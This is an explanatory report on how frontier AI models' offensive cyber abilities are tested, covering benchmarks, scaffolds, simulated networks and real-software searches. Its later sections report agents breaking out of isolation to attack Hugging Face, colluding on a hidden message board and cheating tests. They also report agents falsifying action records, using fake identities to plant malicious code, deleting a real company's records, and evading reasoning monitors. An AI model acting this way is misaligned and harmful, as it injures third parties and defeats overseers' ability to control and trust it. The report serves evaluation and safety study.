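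Small budgets lower scores, especially for the most capable models, whereas memory and lucky shortcuts raise them. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task on ExploitGym instead of two hours. Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about half an hour, with roughly 15 successes, but the stronger model, Mythos Preview, was still adding successes well after two hours. A two-hour limit therefore understates what Mythos Preview can do, while having little effect on Opus 4.6's score.

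There is no neutral way to set the limit. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because some models respond faster than others, and they note that some models in the two-hour ExploitGym test took about eight times as many steps as others. They count rounds of action instead. But OpenAI blames this kind of limit for Sol's 5.5% on the newer V8 flaws, and says that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times Sol's first figure and a little over three times the second, a comparison OpenAI put in a footnote.

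A model can also fail because it gives up or refuses. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 succeeded on seven tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. In the transcripts, Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited, so its low score is as consistent with quitting sooner as with being a less capable hacker. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds because the testers' special access turned off the filters but not the refusals it had learned in training.

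The scaffold also affects this. In Lee and Brumley's study, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws when it was given reminders to keep going, up from 13 without them. With the same reminders, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 16 to eight, while technical failures ended about three times as many of its runs. Using the same scaffold for every model can favour whichever model it suits. Giving each model its own developer's scaffold, as Wang and colleagues did, makes it harder to tell how much of the result comes from the model.

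### When the scaffold does the work

A good scaffold can also make a weak model look capable. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, showed this at the Simula research centre in Norway with a model small enough to run on a laptop. It has 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. They wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws in it and built a system around the model to find them. The system included conventional tools that search code for suspicious patterns, and handmade inputs likely to cause crashes.

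The full system found all nine flaws. Riegler and colleagues then removed the hand-made parts and tested the model alone on the same program. The model produced no input that crashed the program through any of the flaws, and it pointed to the right line of code for only two. Almost all of the original result had come from ordinary security software, so a report that credited the model with all nine flaws would have greatly overstated its hacking ability.

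The researchers had adjusted their system against these same nine flaws through five versions, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software. An early version scored 100% by reading the answers from comments in the code. The researchers accept both points and base their conclusion on the gap between the two results, which is sound. They also make the broader claim that capability figures for a model alone are misleading for everything from small models to the most advanced, though they admit they never tested whether a larger model would have closed the gap by itself.

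In ExploitBench, moving GPT-5.5 from the plain scaffold to Codex gained it full code execution on one flaw and cut the average cost of an attempt from $51 to $10. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 flaws with the plain scaffold, so changing the model made far more difference on this test than changing the scaffold. The effect varies with the kind of task, however. Riegler and colleagues cite other work in which the choice of scaffold moved success rates on a set of command-line tasks from 20% to 80%. A developer can show how much the scaffold contributes to its own results by running it with and without the model, or with a much weaker model, and publishing both scores.

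### Combining the tests into one index

Since every benchmark has its own faults, Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into a single index in June 2026. The index included AISI's challenges and simulated networks, Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench, which tests whether models can steal from programs that hold cryptocurrency. Epoch AI's method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so that a model gains more from doing well on a hard test than on an easy one. A simple average would not work because the tests differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them.

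Leading models' scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. At the earlier pace, a model this capable would have appeared in about November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

The index helps explain why people disagreed about Mythos Preview. Some compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was only about as good. Others relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum, so a large difference in ability could produce only a small difference in score.

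Even the low end of the interval puts Mythos Preview ahead of the trend, so there is good evidence for a jump. The size of the jump is much less certain. Much of it comes from four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's simulated networks. Epoch AI also had to combine scores from single attempts with scores that counted the best of eight or more attempts, and developers reported many of the numbers themselves. Epoch AI assumed that 65% of ExploitGym's tasks have a solution, but found that any figure of 50% or above gave similar results.

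The index mostly measures the ability to exploit flaws that somebody has already found. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, and it was much less sure that Mythos Preview had made a comparable leap in that skill.

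## Testing whole attacks in simulated networks

Taking control of one program rarely gives an attacker everything they want, because the files worth stealing are often on another computer that can take dozens more steps to reach. Testers study this longer process in simulated networks called cyber ranges, where the model has to choose which machines to attack, use what it learns on one to get into the next, and change its approach when something fails.

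Recovering from failure matters more as an attack gets longer. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of completing each one. If a single failure ends the attempt, the model will finish 0.95^32, or about 19%, of its attacks. If it can notice each failure and retry that step once with the same chance of success, it will finish about 92%. Two models with similar scores on single challenges can therefore get very different results in a simulated network.

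### The UK institute's first two ranges

AISI built a simulated corporate network, or range, called The Last Ones. The attack on it has 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. A second range, Cooling Tower, tests a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a factory or power plant. In both ranges, the network is small and undefended, and the model starts with access to it.

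*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the two ranges. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o (August 2024), completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, while the newest, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), averaged 9.8.

The best single run reached 22 of the 32 steps. That sounds like more than two-thirds of the attack, but Folkerts and colleagues equated it with about six of the 14 hours they thought an expert would need, or 43% of the work. The remaining steps were harder, so a count of steps makes an unfinished attack look closer to success than it was. (AISI's later figure of 20 hours for the same range shows how rough these estimates are.)

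On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third. Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the range when AISI first tested the model in April 2026, but it got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Testing steps in sequence has this drawback in general, because a model that fails early never reaches the later steps, even those it could have done. A set of separate challenges would test each skill.

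### What a bigger token budget buys

Letting a model use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million increased the number of steps it completed by up to 59%. Folkerts and colleagues found that progress was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. They saw no sign of a limit, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get these gains.

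Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and, in AISI's April results, 16 steps with 100 million, so about six more steps took another 90 million tokens. If each tenfold increase kept adding about six steps, the next six would take another 900 million. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, so switching to the newer model added about as many steps as giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens.

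An attacker who cannot get the best model may therefore be able to make up some of the difference with money. This situation is realistic because the strongest models are usually closed and the ones anyone can download are weaker. In 2025, AISI found open-weight models six to ten months behind the frontier, and it measured smaller gaps in a later comparison covering progress up to February 2026. But in July the British and American government evaluators reported, through NIST, that Kimi K3, which its developer was about to release for download, performed significantly below the leading models on The Last Ones.

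### Two versions of Mythos Preview

In April, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the corporate range, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps over all ten, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the newer checkpoint's results under the same name, Mythos Preview.

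OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out between the two sets of Mythos Preview results, which made comparisons confusing. gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the corporate range in two of ten attempts and described it as matching Mythos Preview. AISI's later figure for GPT-5.5 was three of ten, which equals the score of the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and is half that of the second. GPT-5.5 could therefore look tied with Mythos Preview or far behind it, depending on which Mythos Preview result a reader had seen. The Decoder added to the confusion by labelling OpenAI's results "GPT-5.5-Cyber", the name of a different version of the model.

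The table shows the published results with 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard choice that works reasonably well for small samples. Each interval is a range of underlying success rates consistent with the observed results.

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | 95% interval | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | None |
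| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6–51% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 3 of 10 |

All of these intervals overlap. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two models are equally good, but a direct comparison of the two checkpoints is also inconclusive. Together they succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, chance would still split those nine successes six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. The scores on the corporate range therefore don't show that the newer checkpoint was better than either the first checkpoint or GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the first could not, and that is stronger evidence that it had improved.

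AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one has not fully tested its product, and a published score is hard to interpret if readers don't know which version was tested.

### Time horizons

AISI has too few ranges to calculate a trend, so it estimates the speed of progress from its collection of single hacking tasks. It uses a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

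To calculate the horizon, AISI first assigns each task the time an expert would need to complete it. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. To get a doubling time, it fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date.

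The estimated doubling time was eight months in November 2025. By February 2026, AISI had revised it to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. At the slower rate, a horizon becomes about 2.8 times as long in a year, compared with about 5.9 times at the faster rate. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take a little over three years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but the tasks were too easy to show by how much. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed it. If a model never fails, AISI can't measure the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. AISI kept the limit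 low partly for this reason, and acknowledges that the low limit understates what the models can do.

The figure of 4.7 months doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each earlier model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks. The two separate sets of tasks agree, which is good evidence that horizons were doubling every four to five months up to early 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the period since, when AISI's tasks became too easy for the best models. It also doesn't show how quickly models were getting better at linking tasks together. AISI needed harder ranges to test that.

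### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. In the earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to know whether models could find a route in Zero Energy that nobody had planted, in a network whose design had passed a security review. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI spent five months building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

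GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95% interval of about 76% to 100% for the success rate, so the small sample is much less of a problem here than in the comparison of the two Mythos checkpoints.

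GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429. The widely reported figures of five hours and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run. As Thesis9 points out, the five months that some coverage contrasted with those five hours was the time people took to build the range, not to complete it.

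The two Astra models behaved in ways AISI had not previously seen in its ranges. They formed theories about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zero Energy had no intended solution for a model to recognise, so the result is better evidence of independent planning than a success on The Last Ones.

The evidence that the models could break in from outside is weaker, because a set-up error initially gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They still had no login details. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards this as similar to starting with a foothold inside the network. The next version will test starting outside and starting inside separately. The network was also smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

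AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, particularly the condition about novel attacks on hardened targets. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right, because OpenAI's framework doesn't define "hardened", and Zero Energy is closer to a well-configured network than to one of the best-defended systems in the world.

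Without waiting for tests on better-defended networks, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### An open set of ranges

AISI keeps its ranges private, so outsiders can't repeat its tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set that anyone can run. The researchers, at Fudan University in China, divided an attack into two stages and tested each separately. In the first stage, the model has to break in through a website. This stage includes 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Eighteen were zero-days that the researchers had reported to the software's developers, 56 were already public, and the researchers planted the other 36. In the second stage, the model starts at an entry point to one of eight simulated company networks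 and has to take over as many machines as it can. The networks contain 156 machines, but 113 of them are decoys that lead nowhere.

The researchers tested six combinations of model and scaffold. The best, GPT-5.5 in Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the later-stage tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved nearly as many web tasks (14.5%) but only 15.0% of the later-stage tasks, excluding 12 attempts in which it refused to continue.

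Liu and colleagues label these scores "Pass@3 (Avg.)", but they are average success rates over three attempts. On the usual pass@3, which requires only one success, GPT-5.5 scored 28.2% and 43.9%. The gap between the two measures reflects how much its performance varied between attempts. In one network, it failed to attack a service with a standard tool on one attempt but succeeded on another by writing its own exploit.

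The researchers gave credit for individual machines, so GPT-5.5's later-stage score of 31.7% is not the share of networks it took over. The best systems captured nearly everything in some networks but never got beyond the entry point in others. The score is also not comparable with GPT-5.5's three complete takeovers in ten attempts on The Last Ones, although the numbers are similar.

The systems failed mostly because they didn't look in the right places. In the web tasks, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those that were six away. Telling the systems which pages contained flaws raised their scores by as much as 22 percentage points. The exploit benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model a flaw to work on, so they leave out much of what these systems did poorly. Inside the networks, the systems wasted effort on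 decoys. In one case they took over a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have let them continue.

GPT-5.5 is much weaker than the Astra models, but the test conditions also held it back. Each task had a two-hour limit, with at most 150 actions in the web stage and 500 in the later stage. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so none of its 12 successful runs would have finished within that limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger budgets or better tools might raise the scores, so their results are more useful for showing where an attack fails than for estimating a model's maximum ability.

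### When nobody is defending the network

AISI's first two ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network and responding. A model can finish such a range with an attack that a real security team would notice within minutes, before disconnecting the affected machines. The results therefore can't show whether the model could avoid detection, keep its access once someone tried to remove it, or do lasting damage.

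Ranges without defenders also leave out the value of speed, because an attack that takes 42 hours scores the same as one that takes five. In a company with a security team, the slower attack gives people many more chances to stop it. The drop in median time from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore matter more than their nearly identical success rates suggest.

An undefended range is a fair approximation of some victims' networks. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, and criminals can choose the easiest target. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to one, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

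The Fudan researchers made some of their networks harder to attack. They installed antivirus software in some networks and set up honeypots in others, which are fake systems that exist only to reveal intruders. In selected networks, an AI defender reacted to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The attacking systems sometimes got past the antivirus software after it had blocked their first attempt, but they repeatedly triggered the honeypots and left warnings in the logs that could have exposed them in a real attack. The researchers can't tell from the scores how much the defences alone slowed the attackers, because the networks also differed in size and layout. To measure that, they would need to run the same network with and without a defender.

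AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Until it publishes results from them, some of the best evidence on stealth comes from Irregular's tests of individual skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's network attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 52% on evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. On Zero Energy, which didn't require evading a human defender, Sol failed completely and Astra succeeded in every finished run. The Zero Energy results may therefore exaggerate how much more dangerous Astra is than Sol to a company with a good security team.

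## Testing on real software and the harm it can do

Testers can avoid the contamination that affects older hacking tests by having the model search current software for a zero-day. The model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, although it may borrow an idea from a similar one, as a human researcher would. The search also helps the software's maker, who can fix what the model finds.

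*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave both reasons for moving Anthropic's testing to real software. By then, Mythos Preview had nearly saturated the company's older tests.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's team concentrated on memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program uses the computer's memory. Experts have already removed the easy ones from important software, so finding another is a demanding test. These flaws are also easy to confirm, because a standard tool detects the faulty memory use when it happens. When Opus 4.6 reported 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, all 112 were real. The results are therefore reliable, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of flaws, such as a website that lets customers see one another's records. To recognize that flaw, a tester has to know the site's intended rules.

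In the Firefox test, Carlini and colleagues measured how often each model could turn known flaws into working exploits, rather than whether it could find zero-days. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs the code in web pages, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, had fixed them all in version 148. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it gained some control over the processor without finishing the exploit. Many of the 181 successful attempts may use the same flaw. The exploits also worked against one part of the browser running by itself, and a real attacker would still need a way past Firefox's other defences. But both models had the same task, and a rise from two to 181 is far too large to be chance.

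Another of Anthropic's tests has the model both find flaws and exploit them. It uses about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a long-running effort to find crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on a five-level scale, from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does).

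| Model | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 and 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | 150–175 at level 1, about 100 at level 2 | One, at level 3 | None |
| Mythos Preview | 595 in total | A handful | 10 |

Each of the ten full takeovers was of a different, fully patched program. About one run in 700 ended in a full takeover. That rate can be enough for an attacker, who may need only one of those programs and can try each entry point more than once.

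Mythos Preview also rated the severity of the flaws it found. Expert contractors reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of them, and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if its ratings were equally accurate for the flaws nobody had yet reviewed, the model had found more than a thousand further critical ones. That extrapolation is bold because the company sent reviewers the reports that looked most severe, and the model could rate those accurately but overrate the rest.

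### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox that Mythos Preview had found. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the same model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI reports that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the tools he already had.

The two results are compatible. Firefox is a far larger program than curl, and curl's maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over their code before Mythos Preview was tested on it, so there may have been very little left to find. A count of zero-days therefore depends on the condition of the software as well as the ability of the model.

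Test results also depend on how much the testers spend. Carlini and colleagues ran their system a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for just under $20,000, and found several dozen flaws. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Someone who paid for only ten runs might have concluded that the model was bad at finding flaws.

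Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of free use, so some of the increase may reflect a large amount of new searching that older models could have done too. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in an entire program.

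In the OSS-Fuzz test, every model got the same number of runs, which makes their results easier to compare. At the two lowest levels, which mostly reflect finding a flaw, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes as either older model. It reached the highest level ten times, while the older models never did. This fits Epoch AI's doubts about whether the model made as big a leap in finding flaws as in exploiting them.

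Epoch AI thinks the model's clearest advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Both save time for the people who check the reports. These advantages may come from its skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

### FrontierCyber

A zero-day search is hard to repeat. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and published it, the next model is tested on different software, and its training data may describe the flaw. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* aims to make results comparable while still using real targets. These include phones, routers, databases and online services, with their normal defences switched on. Irregular doesn't plant flaws in them or tell the model where to look.

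Each challenge specifies the system to attack, the goal and the starting position. The goal might be to read the messages on a phone, starting from an ordinary app with no special permissions. Every model gets the same tools, information and budget. It may use any method of attack, but it succeeds only if it retrieves a hidden piece of text that achieving the goal would reveal.

When a challenge has no planted flaw, Irregular can't know how hard it is, or even whether anyone could complete it. It estimates the difficulty beforehand from features such as the complexity of the code and how thoroughly other people have examined it, and sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. It then checks the estimates against models' results. Any one estimate may be badly wrong, so Irregular judges a model on the whole set. Astra's failure on every Elite challenge is harder to interpret, because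 the challenges may have been too hard for Astra or some may have had no solution.

Irregular gets more information from failed attempts by recording partial progress. On one phone, it installed an app with an unusual name that a web browser has no legitimate way to learn. If the name appeared in the model's reasoning during an attack through the browser, the model had probably found a real flaw, even if the attack failed. Experts review such cases with help from an AI grader that Irregular has calibrated against their judgements.

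Real systems also change. A patch can make a challenge harder, and a published flaw can make it easier. Irregular therefore accepts comparisons only between models that it tests on the same version of the challenges at the same time. Even if the version hasn't changed, results from June and September are not comparable, because someone may have published a solution in between. A developer that wants to track its models over a year would have to rerun the old models alongside each new one.

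Early runs revealed previously unknown flaws in several real systems, and Irregular has been reporting them to the makers. On one phone, a model combined several flaws to reach private information.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Irregular's phones and routers are real devices included in the test, but in the summer of 2026, agents in several cyber evaluations attacked systems outside the test.

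That July, OpenAI was running the exploit benchmark ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards. It intended to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Some others refused, and a few objected on the board.

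OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and login details for the company's messaging system. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds to these targets a user account on another service, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

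Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. The company connected the two events on 20 July and publicly disclosed its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Its full report and the outside investigation both came out on 26 August.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about similar activity, but according to Axios, the staff on duty decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system without learning how much the agents had been communicating, and cyber testing resumed. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations.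 It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

#### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents had already obtained the hidden text they needed by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had read that ExploitGym also checks whether a model used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing. Early reports, such as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), had instead described models going to extreme lengths to get the test's solution.

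The missing check also affects how to read OpenAI's scores from that set-up, because any captured flag counts towards them. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had between them produced a correct answer to 700 of the 898 tasks, or 78%, which is more than the 60–70% that the benchmark's creators thought possible. Some of these answers may well have come from other flaws or from cheating.

No OpenAI model had ever solved the other 198 tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. ExploitGym's impossible tasks make scores harder to interpret, but they also turned out to be a safety problem, because persistent agents with no legitimate way to succeed kept looking for other ways.

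Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They spent six days at the company and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, relying heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. These limits make the exact counts uncertain, but the main findings agree with OpenAI's account.

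In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of what they appeared to have done. The changes were small, but they matter for other evaluations too, because testers and the AI judges that score some benchmarks use such records to decide whether a success was genuine.

### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The data came from a cyber range test that had been running since 25 July. The institute stopped every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs.

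Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. If they had been independent, chance would have produced such an uneven split between Mythos 5 and Sol only about 2% of the time.

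In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful programs. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

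The agents reached the internet without breaking out of anything, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision soon enough. OpenAI (2026) notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. This mistake does not fully explain the behavior, because the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

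In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test for AISI with simulated targets to investigate whether Mythos 5 had thought the people were part of the simulation. The model often reasoned that the people were not real, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

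### Tests that were online by mistake

The clearest damage came from simple configuration errors. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cyber evaluations. The partner that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

In one case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from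 January 2026, among records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also corrected its original explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models sincerely mistook real targets for simulated ones. After further experiments, it concluded that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was online. In a simulated version of a similar task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because the company had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, its first account of the models' beliefs relied too much on what the models had written.

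OpenAI reported a similar error in a test that Irregular ran. One of OpenAI's models attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name. Irregular paused the evaluations, added safeguards and began writing guidance on running cyber tests safely.

### New rules for testing

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's NCSC, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that these incidents involved different failures but shared a lack of monitoring. "You just don’t test without monitoring," he said. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all since required more monitoring. Anthropic set out its rules in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), and AISI described its changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026).

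| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Stronger barriers between risky tests and the internet | None by default, with a check before every evaluation | Staff must justify it each time |
| Monitoring | AI monitors read models' reasoning in all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | A live monitor ends the run and alerts a person | Live monitoring can flag or block actions |
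| Task design | Training rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken | Testers confirm that a solution exists and state what is off limits | Extra checks that the intended route works |
| Restarting | Some research work resumed in stages | Internal and outside cyber tests resumed by 31 August | Most testing resumed by 1 October |

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices. One is to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts about the test. If a tester states a fact that is false, the model has reason to doubt that anything else it sees is real. Another is to have the model try to escape the test environment before the test begins, under close supervision, and report any way out it finds.

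OpenAI's new procedures deal with the alerts its staff missed or misjudged. For the most severe alerts, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company also introduced an alignment test that a model such as Astra must pass before staff can use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Keeping tests offline would have prevented the UK incident and the accidental ones. But it also makes the tests less realistic, because real attackers can download tools and look things up. Scores from offline tests may therefore understate what a model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Giving up some realism is reasonable, at least until evaluators can reliably stop a run that goes beyond its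 permitted limits.

Monitoring is less dependable than the new rules might suggest. Anthropic found that its live monitors would have caught its incidents, but a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

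The rule that tasks must be solvable is hardest to apply to real software. A tester can check that a planted flaw works, but nobody can guarantee that a fully patched phone contains a zero-day. FrontierCyber and Anthropic's own zero-day searches therefore depend on the model stopping and reporting when it has found nothing. Testers who want to measure persistence will have to avoid rewarding models for never giving up.

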